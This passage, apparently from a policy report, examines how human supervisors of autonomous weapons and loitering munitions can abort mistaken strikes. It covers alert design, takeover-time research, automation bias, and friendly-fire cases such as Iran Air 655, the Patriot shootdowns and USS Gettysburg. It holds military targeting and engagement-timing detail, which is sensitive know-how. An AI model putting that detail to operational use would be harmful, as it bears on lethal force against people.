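The message gives separate confidence levels for the radar and the vehicle because a single score would hide the uncertainty that matters. The software may identify a radar with 99% confidence but be unable to identify who is in the vehicle. Puscas criticises interfaces that show the operator, for example, an 87% probability that a target is legitimate. She cannot tell from that number whether 87% is enough or what the other 13% consists of, and she might react differently if it were shown as "13% uncertain".

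The evidence also lets the operator add what she knows about the area. Suppose that 90% of air-defence radars of this type and 5% of civilian weather radars trigger the target profile. If both are equally common in the area, the chance that a match is wrong is 0.05/0.95, or about 5%. If there are four weather radars for each air-defence radar, the chance rises to 0.2/1.1, or about 18%. A commander who tolerates at most a 10% chance of error would accept the match in the first area and reject it in the second, although the sensor reading would be identical. The operator may know about a nearby airport that the software does not take into account.

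The last line of the message matters most if the link fails or the operator is busy. Silence should not count as permission to strike for a drone hunting parked radars, but it may need to for a ship's gun firing at incoming missiles. The operator should know which setting applies before the message arrives, since she may have no time to change it.

### Getting the commander's knowledge to the machine

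A headquarters often learns things that no sensor on the munition could detect, such as the start of a ceasefire. The munition can respond to this information only if someone turns it into a limit that the software can apply.

A ceasefire is the simplest case because the operator can enter it as a time limit. If the fighting must stop at noon and a dive takes 40 seconds, the munition must not begin a dive after 11:59:20. The operator can enter a newly protected site, such as a school that has become a shelter, as coordinates with a minimum distance around them. The operator should see the excluded area on a map before it takes effect, because a mistyped coordinate could protect an empty field and leave the school exposed.

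A friendly patrol is harder to protect because it moves. Suppose the commander forbids strikes within 500 metres of the patrol, which can travel at 20 kilometres an hour. Three minutes after reporting its position, the patrol could be a kilometre away, so the excluded area needs a radius of 1.5 kilometres. After ten minutes the radius is about 3.8 kilometres, which may cover the whole search area. The munition should then stop attacking until the patrol reports again.

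The information also has to reach whoever controls the weapon. A staff officer who hears about a ceasefire or a patrol may not know that a munition is in the air, or who is supervising it. At Kunduz, the US military already had the hospital's location, but nobody connected it with the gunship's target. A headquarters that keeps a current list of active weapons, their search areas and their operators can pass the news to the right person. When the operator sends a new limit, the munition's software should confirm it and report any conflict with what the munition is already doing.

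In "Meaningful Human Command" (2026), Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues develop Devitt's idea of the same name and imagine this kind of exchange with an uncrewed ground vehicle. In their fictional mission, a commander orders the vehicle, which is not a weapon, to carry a wounded soldier to hospital and to put concealment before speed. It must report immediately if its risk of detection rises above the normal range, and send a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey time. The vehicle repeats the main points of the order back before it leaves.

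On the way, dust makes the vehicle easier to see, so it slows down, which adds 2% to 3% to the journey, and notifies the commander. It then encounters a fallen tree and asks the commander whether to take a detour that would add 7%. The message does not get through, and the vehicle takes the detour without guidance. The commander receives a notification partway through and approves the detour.

The thresholds and the read-back would also suit a weapon. The thresholds set which changes the machine may handle alone, and the read-back lets the commander correct a misunderstanding before the mission begins. But the vehicle's response to silence would be dangerous in a weapon. A wrong detour may waste minutes, and the commander can still order another route, but a commander consulted after a strike cannot undo any deaths it caused. A loitering munition that reaches one of its reporting limits and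 gets no answer should hold or leave.

The story is invented, so it provides no evidence that a machine could interpret a spoken order reliably. Hepworth and colleagues accept that machines can follow a commander's intent only in some contexts. *What, Why and When*, a review of military human-machine teams by Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024), lists two-way communication and interfaces among the unresolved problems. For now, it is safer to give a weapon new information as a time, an area and a list of excluded places than as an instruction to "be careful near the school".

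### Losing the picture while the machine works

People who watch automation do a job tend to understand the situation less well than people who do the job themselves. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, using a navigation task and an expert system (software that applies specialist knowledge to a problem). When the expert system failed, participants who understood the situation less well took longer to make decisions. How much understanding they lost depended strongly on how much control they had while working with the system.

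Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone watching a computer plan a route can see the whole map without working out why one road is better than another, as they would have to if they planned it themselves. An operator who has watched a munition search for an hour may have seen every radar signal and still not know why the software rejected three of them. When the software prompts her for a decision on the fourth, she has to work that out. Navigating with an expert system is very different from carrying out a strike, but the problem they measured, slow decisions once the automation can no longer handle the task, would use up the time available to abort.

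Making the automation more reliable can make the problem worse. Puscas cites Endsley's "automation conundrum", in which the more capable and reliable automation becomes, the less likely operators are to notice critical information and the less able they are to take over. They get less practice and have fewer reasons to look closely. This can also lead them to accept a wrong answer, which is a separate problem from losing track of events, though both can affect the same operator.

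One possible remedy is to leave people part of the work. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes an experiment that compared several ways of dividing a control task between a person and a computer. Boulanin and colleagues cite British military research which found that people are far more engaged when they search for a known object or explore for anomalies. In the radar attack, the operator could search the video for civilians, a task the munition cannot do. This would keep her attention on the fact most likely to require an abort, and is more useful than answering periodic prompts to check that the system is working.

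### Takeover times in automated cars

Driving research gives the most detailed measurements of how quickly people resume control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all using driving simulators, that contained 520 average or median takeover times. The time ran from a warning or hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Liang and colleagues report that these times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

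Part of this range reflects how long drivers chose to take rather than how long they needed. In one study, participants braked 0.87 seconds after a prominent red stop sign appeared. In another, the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and they took over after an average of 19.8 seconds. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend more research on the difference between drivers' ability to take over and their motivation to do so.

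Averages also hide the slowest people. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individuals may have taken much longer than the averages in this analysis, and that collisions happen at the extremes. The distribution has a long tail of slow responses, which raised the mean about 12% above the median in 14 of the studies that reported both figures. If a weapon's designers allowed only the average time for a response, a substantial share of handovers would come too late.

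A takeover continues after the person touches the controls. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* (2022) analysed 540 takeovers. Drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press the takeover button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the car, about seven seconds in total. The time to regain control varied much more than the time to press the button, and reached 21.2 seconds.

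Some cars leave far less time than that. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes road tests of two cars that issued takeover requests as they were about to leave their lanes. One issued its request an average of 0.56 seconds before crossing the line, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Both requests came too late for an average driver to respond. A weapon's request for a decision half a second before the last moment for an abort would also come too late, even though the weapon's designers could claim that a human had been consulted.

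Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment, and when the warning used sound or vibration. Drivers were slower when they were holding a device or doing another visual task. Age had no consistent effect. An operator who is typing a report when the munition prompts her for a decision is therefore likely to respond more slowly, and a warning on a screen she is not watching is a poor choice.

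People who take control from a machine more quickly may do it less well. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* (2023) found that drivers reacted sooner in more urgent situations but handled the car more abruptly and took over less well, which it attributes to a lack of time to take in the surrounding traffic. In an attack, the equivalent mistake would be to steer a munition away from a van and into a house.

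Drivers can also be warned too early. In a review of 100 articles, Liang and colleagues find that takeovers improve when drivers have some time to spare, but get worse when they have too much, and that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. The researchers propose that each car should predict how long its driver needs and add a buffer. If software predicted that a munition's operator needed 15 seconds to understand and decide, and added a seven-second buffer, it would have to alert her 22 seconds before the last moment she could send an abort.

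Such a prediction would require information about the operator. The December 2025 study *Highly automated driving* found that, of the personal abilities it tested, working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a short time) mattered most for avoiding a collision during a takeover, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. Drivers with more inhibitory control, the ability to suppress an impulse, were more likely to crash. The study did not test whether working memory also matters to someone comparing a target, a map and a fuel limit, though it plausibly might. Puscas describes air traffic simulations that used eye movements to estimate mental workload, and reports that military interfaces using such data were still largely exploratory in 2022.

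The driving times are a poor guide to how long an abort decision takes. Drivers see the road directly and usually know at once what they need to avoid. A weapon's operator may be looking at a delayed and narrow video image, and has to judge whether a van is civilian, perhaps while an enemy is trying to deceive her. If the munition is already in its final dive, she also can't gain time to work out what is happening, as a driver can by braking gently. But a trained operator watching her screen may notice a warning sooner than a driver reading a phone.

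The research supports planning for slow responses as well as average ones, using warnings that people can hear or feel, and practising takeovers. These findings concern attention and movement, which matter for both drivers and weapon operators. They do not show that 2.72 seconds, or even seven, is enough to decide whether to call off a strike. Only trials with realistic attacks could establish how long trained crews need, and those trials would have to measure whether crews decided correctly as well as how quickly they pressed a button.

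### Displays that show the machine's reasoning

Keeping the operator informed before a handover begins can shorten it. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model for displays that do this, called situation awareness-based agent transparency. Hepworth and colleagues note that it builds on Endsley's theory. At the first level, the display shows the machine's goal and current action. The second adds its reasons, and the third adds the outcome it predicts and how uncertain that is. In the radar attack, the three levels might read "approaching radar", "strongest match in the area" and "dive in 40 seconds, radar may stop transmitting first".

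Experiments with groups of robots have produced mixed results on whether more of this information improves understanding. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020) compared ways of displaying and controlling robot collectives, which are large groups that act together. The researchers expected one combination of display and control to give operators a significantly better understanding and a lower workload, but the results did not support this. The accuracy of operators' understanding varied with the level of understanding being measured, and workload varied with the kind of effort.

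Operators used less physical effort with collectives that could make decisions without their influence, but they found the version that gave them more control less mentally demanding and less frustrating, possibly because they could speed up or slow down the decisions. More automation therefore doesn't always make the job easier. Operators also did better with a display that showed each collective as a whole than with one that showed every robot. For a swarm of 50 munitions, an outline of the group with a few marked exceptions might therefore work better than 50 moving symbols.

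In *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2021), participants directing robots played a game with each of four display modes and rated their awareness after each one. Their ratings of the situation's instability, variability and familiarity did not differ significantly between modes. Such ratings are a weak test of the awareness an abort decision needs, because a person who has missed a van does not know that her awareness is poor. Endsley developed a stricter method, in which researchers stop a simulation without warning, hide the screens and ask participants what was happening.

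Puscas cites research in which information about a system's uncertainty improved performance, including when people took over from the system. This supports the part of Chen's model that calls for the system to disclose its uncertainty. But Puscas warns that explanations can overwhelm operators, strengthen a mistaken idea of how the system works, or persuade them to accept a result they should have checked. A display that gives fluent reasons for choosing a radar as the target could draw the operator's attention away from a van beside the radar.

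### Interface advice and the limits of time

SIPRI and UNIDIR both recommend interfaces that keep operators mentally involved. From the technical literature, Boulanin and colleagues draw recommendations to:

- adapt the format of information to the place where the operator works;
- allow for differences in skill and experience;
- help the operator understand the wider context;
- let her concentrate on her main task instead of the machine's movements; and
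- show how accurate the information is, possibly with colours.

According to Puscas, operators of reconnaissance drones preferred to "fly the camera", so designers looked for controls that would let them point it without steering the aircraft directly. A loitering munition's operator could similarly mark an area to watch and let the software choose the flight path. This would leave her more attention for what the camera shows, but she would still need a way to send a direct abort command.

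Puscas adds that an interface should show which mode the automation is in and how close it is to its limits, and support the change to manual control. The operator must be able to observe the system's status and predict and influence its behaviour. This becomes harder if the software continues to learn after training, because the situation, the operator's expectations and the software's behaviour may all change at once. The interface then has to show how the software has changed. For example, if a munition has begun to treat a new kind of signal as a target, the interface should alert the operator before the munition detects such a signal.

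The Department of Defense requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. Puscas warns against reading this as a demand for simple screens, since a simple screen can hide a system's complexity without reducing it. A single green light may be easy to read, but it would not help an operator understand why a munition had changed course. Training has to supply some of that understanding before the mission. Boulanin and colleagues say that users need to be able to predict how the weapon will operate in the circumstances, but do not need to know its inner workings in depth.

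More information takes longer to read. The message in the table contains 66 words, which take about 16 seconds to read at a typical speed of four words a second. That is no problem when the munition can circle for six minutes. But if it is in a dive with 20 seconds left, and sending the command and pulling out take three of those, the operator would have less than a second to decide. The Patriot crews involved in mistaken shootdowns in 2003 had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, according to Puscas, so reading 40 words would have taken all of that time.

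For a dive, the message could be shortened to "Vehicle at target. Breaking off unless you confirm." The operator can read this in two seconds and learn what has changed, what the system will do by default and what she can choose. The full evidence can appear underneath for an operator who has time to use it. The short message works only if the commander has already made an unidentified vehicle an abort criterion. Otherwise the operator would need much of the longer message.

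Dividing the work between several people is another way to deal with too much information. Boulanin and colleagues report a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to supervise uncrewed vehicles safely:

*N*<sub>h</sub> = *N*<sub>v</sub> + *N*<sub>p</sub> + 1,

where *N*<sub>v</sub> is the number of vehicles, *N*<sub>p</sub> the number of payloads they carry, and the extra person is a safety officer. The radar attack uses a munition and a camera drone. With one payload on each, the formula gives five people. One could watch the target, another the surroundings and another the condition of the munition, so that no single person has to follow everything.

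Each extra person also adds a point where understanding has to pass from one person to another. If the person watching the surroundings sees the van but has to tell the safety officer, who then tells the operator, the team may lose more seconds than it saves. Anyone on the team should therefore be able to suspend the attack directly, as with the artillery's "check firing" command. For a swarm of 50 munitions with one payload each, the formula would require 101 people. Few commanders would assign that many to a weapon meant to save manpower, so whoever supervises the swarm will have to rely on summaries of what most of it is doing.

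## Why operators let a mistaken engagement continue

A supervisor with enough time, a working link and a clear display may still let a mistaken attack continue. Psychologists have studied three causes. The first is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. The second is a lapse of attention, often after uneventful hours, in which the supervisor misses the evidence. The third is a heavy workload, when she is alert and sceptical but busy with something else.

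In the radar attack, a biased operator sees the van and assumes that the munition's software has accounted for it. An inattentive operator doesn't notice the van, and an overloaded one is guiding a second munition when the van arrives. A louder warning might help the inattentive and overloaded operators, but the biased operator already knows about the van.

### What the experiments measured

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) measured automation bias in a flight simulation. Some students had a computer aid that monitored the instruments and was usually right, while others worked without it. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, even though reliable instruments contradicted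 it.

In a smaller experiment using a military task, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people decide which unit should attack which target, with help from imperfect software. Good advice made them faster and bad advice made them less accurate. When the software was usually reliable, its mistakes reduced accuracy more if it recommended a decision than if it only organised the information. This is a reason for a system to show an operator the evidence about a radar before it recommends a strike.

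Knowing a little about AI may not protect people from trusting it too much. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an algorithm. Those who knew least about AI were slightly wary of it, and those who knew a little were the most likely to overtrust it. The effect levelled off among the best informed. The participants were members of the public, but the result suggests that a short introductory course could make a new operator more trusting.

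People miss more when they watch for a long time and when what they are looking for is rare. Someone supervising a reliable weapon faces both difficulties, because she may watch for hours and very few of its engagements will be wrong. To study why British radar operators missed submarines during long watches, Norman Mackworth (1948) had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, and performance declined little after that. In a simulated baggage search, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

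In the workload experiment closest to an abort decision, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to urgent targets. With 16 missiles, participants performed significantly worse on three measures and understood the situation less well. Cummings and Guerlain suggest that performance declines once an operator is busy more than 70% of the time.

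Overload can also look like excessive trust. In another flight simulation, Parasuraman and colleagues (1993) had people do two other tasks while software monitored an engine. Participants noticed about a third of the software's failures when its reliability was constant and about four-fifths when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they caught nearly all of them. Some apparent overtrust may therefore be a busy person's reasonable decision to check reliable systems less often.

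### A good supervisor with a bad record

Even a careful supervisor may learn not to intervene. Suppose an autonomous weapon starts 500 engagements, 10 of them mistaken. Its supervisor stops six of the mistaken engagements and 2% of the 490 correct ones, or about ten, so most of her interventions are wrong.

| | Wrong engagements | Right engagements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 6 | 10 | 16 |
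| Allowed to continue | 4 | 480 | 484 |
| Total | 10 | 490 | 500 |

About 62% of her aborts are mistakes. Her commander hears about the ten lost targets, but the six bad strikes she prevented may be hard to prove. She also makes fewer correct decisions than a colleague who never aborts, 486 out of 500 compared with his 490. If her superiors judge her on that count, she will probably learn to abort less.

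That would be a mistake if wrong strikes do much more harm than missed ones. *H* is the harm from striking a wrong target, and *V* is the loss from sparing a right one. With *H* = 9*V*, as for the truck, her six correct aborts prevent 54*V* of harm and her ten mistaken ones lose 10*V*. Her aborts are worthwhile as long as a wrong strike is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a missed target. For a ship under missile attack, where *V* = 4*H*, the same record would be disastrous, because her aborts would prevent 6*H* of harm but lose 40*H*.

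A more reliable weapon makes her look worse. If only one engagement in 500 is wrong and her skill stays the same, about 94% of her aborts will be mistakes. More generally, let *w* be the share of engagements that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong ones she stops and *f* the share of right ones she stops. The proportion of her aborts that are correct is

*ws* / (*ws* + (1 − *w*)*f*).

With the original figures, for half her aborts to be correct, she would have to reduce her mistaken stops from 2% to about 1.2% of right engagements. Better evidence could help her do this. If a second camera let her stop eight of the ten wrong engagements and only 0.5% of the right ones, about three-quarters of her aborts would be correct.

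The other solution is to let her suspend an attack instead of cancelling it, so that stopping a correct one does less harm. Suppose she then intervenes at the slightest doubt, suspending nine of the ten wrong engagements and 49 of the right ones. If there is a one in five chance of losing the target while she checks, as in the earlier truck example, the average loss from each needless suspension is 0.2*V*. The total for all 49 is 9.8*V*, about the same as for her ten mistaken cancellations, but she catches nine wrong strikes instead of six. Her commander would also see about 39 of the 49 targets struck a few minutes late, which is easier to forgive than a lost target. This works only if there is time for a check and the check settles the question.

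### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system was in a mode in which people decided whether to fire. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used.

The US military's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. His crew told him that an F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship and speeding up, but the ship's recordings showed that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification code. An operator had also picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, and linked it to the airliner.

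The captain considered holding back. The ship broadcast warnings, one of his officers said the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and he let it come closer than the distance at which he had first planned to fire. The missiles then took only about 20 seconds to reach the airliner.

Aegis had measured the aircraft's height correctly, so the central errors were human. Fogarty attributed them to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously fit the data to that expectation. The displays also contributed. The large screens did not show altitude, so an operator had to compare successive numbers on a small one to see whether an aircraft was climbing. Fogarty recommended better displays, and the Navy later began a research programme on making decisions under stress.

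### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot cases involved larger machine errors. On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence, the battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent the electronic "friend or foe" query, got no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

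The battery was working without its usual links to other units because parts of its communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf. FlightGlobal calls this "autonomous mode", but the crew still made the decision to launch.

Accounts of how long the crew had also differ. The Cove, an Australian Army website, counts three minutes from the false classification to the destruction of the jet. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide, and FlightGlobal reports less than a minute. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group, puts the whole event at under ten seconds in a 2026 paper. The board's figure deserves the most weight because the board investigated the accident itself.

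The board also found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. But the Army had trained them to fire early and trust the Patriot, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament that the jet's identification equipment had failed and that the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too wide. He also blamed rules of engagement that were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft (Caplin, 2004).

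The Army responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that somebody would have to take an extra step before a missile could be fired. This safeguard failed on 2 April. Americans for Responsible Innovation, drawing on CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017), describes how a tactical director ordered launchers to "ready" as a preparation. Readiness was the only condition the system still needed to fire, so it immediately engaged its target, a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot died. The director had either never known that the order would have this effect or had forgotten it under pressure, so nobody had the chance to consider stopping the engagement.

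In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* also reports that Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles during the invasion. If so, two of the 11 objects they destroyed were friendly aircraft (18%), far above the 2% error rate in the supervision example. With errors that common, a supervisor who stopped six in ten of them would have quickly built a good record.

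The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. According to SpaceNews, the board concluded that the system had too much autonomy and that its crews should have had a larger role in choosing targets. It also blamed poor identification equipment and the lack of any way to combine the Patriot's radar picture with that of other sensors.

### USS Gettysburg

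Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet moments after its crew of two ejected. The second missed another jet by one or two aircraft lengths. Both launches came within about a minute, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation.

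The captain decided to fire, though press accounts of the heavily redacted report do not give the Aegis mode or how long he had to decide. His ship had just been defending the group against Houthi drones and missiles from Yemen, and his crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new watch had taken over without knowing that the identification system was faulty. Because of the fault, the jets appeared as unknown contacts, and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

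Other equipment that might have corrected them was impaired. Link 16, the network through which ships and jets share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed and the radar aircraft overhead was also having trouble.

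A radio call of "Stop shooting at us" did reach the group and should have stopped the firing. The investigation found that for almost five minutes the battle watch captain, who could have intervened, gave no order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire. The War Zone reports that people ignored or did not hear other calls to stop. An immediate order might have prevented the second launch, but once that missile was in the air, only "hold fire" would have applied to it.

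Kevin Eyer, a retired captain of three Aegis cruisers, published an account in Station HYPO, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, before the Navy released its findings. He claims that an operator on the Gettysburg recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the computer. He also says someone on the carrier announced over the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not insistently enough for anyone to act. Eyer does not name his sources, so these details are less certain than the official findings, but they are consistent with them. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" among the causes, along with too little joint training and poor cohesion across the group.

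The technical faults were in identification and the data links. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that the human errors included failing to tell the new watch about these faults, and that investigators cited the crew's over-reliance on the ship's technology. The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. Officials told reporters that the identification fault had also affected other ships.

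### Had automation already taken the decision?

Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that such failures follow from the way militaries have automated air defence. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems and examined failures involving four. They conclude that as machines took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision and were left with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". On this reading, blaming the operator is misleading because the system's design had already made the job close to impossible.

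The Patriot records strongly support Bode and Watts, who hold that operators need to understand how the system works, understand the situation and be able to question the machine's choices. The Tornado's crew died because operators who had been trained not to question the system acted on what their screen showed. The second shootdown, on 2 April, is even clearer evidence, since the tactical director did not understand how the system worked and triggered a launch without meaning to.

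Iran Air 655 fits less well. Aegis had recorded an altitude that gave the crew of the Vincennes good reason not to fire, but they believed one another's reports instead. Their error was closer to the opposite of automation bias. Bode and Watts can fairly reply that the complex displays made the right data hard to find during a gun battle, but this problem with the interface and workload does not show that the captain, who asked questions, issued warnings and delayed firing, had become a passive supervisor.

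The Gettysburg case, which postdates Bode and Watts's study, only partly fits their account. As they would predict, the crew depended on automatic identification and did not know that it had failed. But the officers who could have stopped the firing had other sources of information and the authority to act, and better-practised officers might have used both. Bode and Watts's account therefore explains the Patriot cases better than the naval ones. Because their study draws on systems that had already been involved in disasters, it also cannot show how often supervisors of those systems intervene successfully.

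### Stops that worked

Successful stops are much less well documented than failures, because a destroyed aircraft leads to an investigation, while an engagement that someone called off may produce only a log entry. The Gettysburg investigation mentions one possible example. The ship had targeted a third jet but did not fire, and the published accounts do not explain why. Someone may have recognised the mistake, or the crew may have run out of time before the jet landed.

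It is also doubtful whether the ship aborted the second missile. In December 2024, Fox News reported that the Navy was looking into whether the Gettysburg had switched off the missile's guidance, and The Washington Times later wrote that the missile "deactivated before impact". Air Force Times and The War Zone describe a near miss in which the pilot accelerated, the missile's motor burned out and it passed behind the jet. Those two accounts come from the aircrew's evidence to the investigation and mention no command from the ship, so it would be unwise to count this as an abort.

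A malfunction, rather than a supervisor, can also keep a mistaken engagement from destroying its target. In February 2024, a German warship fired at an American Reaper drone over the Red Sea, and a malfunction in the ship's radar saved the drone, according to Business Insider.

Clearer examples of human judgement come from outside air defence. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reported a satellite warning of American nuclear missiles as a false alarm, partly because it showed so few of them. He had no weapon to call off, but he rejected a machine's output under great pressure. In May 2021, the Israeli military released footage of a crew calling off an air strike in Gaza after seeing children. Such videos show that crews can stop a strike, but not how often they do, because militaries choose which footage to publish. To measure supervision properly, an armed force would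 have to record every abort and find out afterwards whether it was right.

### Thousands of recommendations

In recent wars, the number of targets has put pressure on human review, even where people still approve each strike. The clearest allegations concern Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and its partner Local Call published Yuval Abraham's interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a system called Lavender that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some said that early in the war they spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mostly to check that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

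Lavender only recommends targets, but supervisors of autonomous weapons could also fail in the way the officers describe. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take one person about 206 hours. If 10% of the names were errors, the system had wrongly marked 3,700 people as militants. Checking for a male voice would catch an error only if the target was a woman or girl.

The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. This denial does not directly address the claim that some officers took 20 seconds, which could be true even if the rules required a longer review. But the accounts of six anonymous officers cannot establish how the whole force worked, and outsiders have no review logs to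 check either version.

The evidence from Ukraine is mostly about how many targets analysts must review. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief reports that Avengers, an AI system that analyses drone and camera footage, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about one every 50 seconds around the clock. Ukrainian officials say that the software only filters, and that people validate the targets and decide which to attack. With ten analysts always on duty, each identification could get more than eight minutes of review, but a single analyst would have little more time per target than the officers in Gaza. The article warns of rubber-stamping but documents no case of it in Ukraine.

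The same article describes a different solution for defence. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor can destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception, because waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than it prevented. This fits the supervision calculation, in which frequent aborts do harm when missing a target has very serious consequences. Omitting the approval step is also more honest than asking an operator to approve hundreds of interceptions that she cannot examine.

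### Remedies for deference

Training with faulty systems has the best experimental support. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automatic aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail occasionally during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though this did not remove the risk of following bad advice. The Patriot crews had lacked this practice. A useful exercise for them would include a friendly jet that the system labels as a missile, and instructors would praise crews who waited, because crews learn to fire at every alarm if every alarm in training is correct.

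Minimum review times are a weaker remedy by themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. It cites a laboratory study of drivers in which people understood hardly anything in under three seconds and gained little after about seven. Commanders could waive the rule, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt.

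The proposed five-second minimum would have changed little in the cases above. The captain of the Vincennes had more than three minutes, the Tornado's attackers had about one minute, and the officers in Gaza reportedly took four times the minimum. A short delay might have given the second Patriot crew a chance to notice that their launcher was about to fire, but the exemption for defensive systems would probably have applied to them. The group accepts that operators need training and a display that shows what the machine's output is based on, as well as time. A review period should at least be long enough for the reviewer to check the evidence, which could take minutes for a parked radar.

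Adding a second reviewer may improve safety less than people expect. In a flight simulation, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that pairs were just as likely as people working alone to miss events the automation had missed and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss events. The Gettysburg had a room full of people who could have corrected the captain, but they were looking at much the same faulty picture.

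How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether she has different evidence. In the supervision example, an equally skilled, independent second reviewer would catch 2.4 of the four wrong engagements the first missed. Mistaken aborts would rise from about ten to about 19, which is tolerable if either reviewer can only suspend the attack. Requiring both to agree before an abort would nearly eliminate mistaken aborts but let more than six of the ten wrong engagements continue. A second reviewer should therefore have her own camera or data source, look for reasons to stop, and be able to suspend the attack without persuading anyone.

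None of these measures helps much if one person supervises too many weapons. Mackworth found that regular breaks kept his observers alert, and Cummings and Guerlain's results are a reason to limit how many missiles each operator handles, but both remedies require more people.

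## Whether the power to abort amounts to human control

Since 2013 the British organisation Article 36 has campaigned for a legal requirement of "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini attribute the phrase's success partly to its ambiguity. Diplomats could endorse it without agreeing on what the person in control has to do.

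One answer is that she has to be able to stop the weapon. The argument runs as follows:

1. The supervisor knows what the weapon is about to strike and who is nearby.
2. She has enough time to stop it.
3. She has the authority to stop it.
4. She is willing to stop it when she should.
5. If such a person lets an attack continue, she controls it.

The supervisor's knowledge, time, authority and willingness can vary from one attack to the next. The last premise is a claim about what control means, and people can dispute it even when she has all four.

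### When a condition is missing

A supervisor who does not know what is happening cannot consent to a strike by letting it continue. Nobody who could have stopped the missile in Kabul had recognised the child on the video, so letting the strike continue did not mean that they accepted the child's death. A supervisor also needs enough time to use the power to abort. The officer at Grdelica saw the train less than a second before impact, which was too late to stop the strike.

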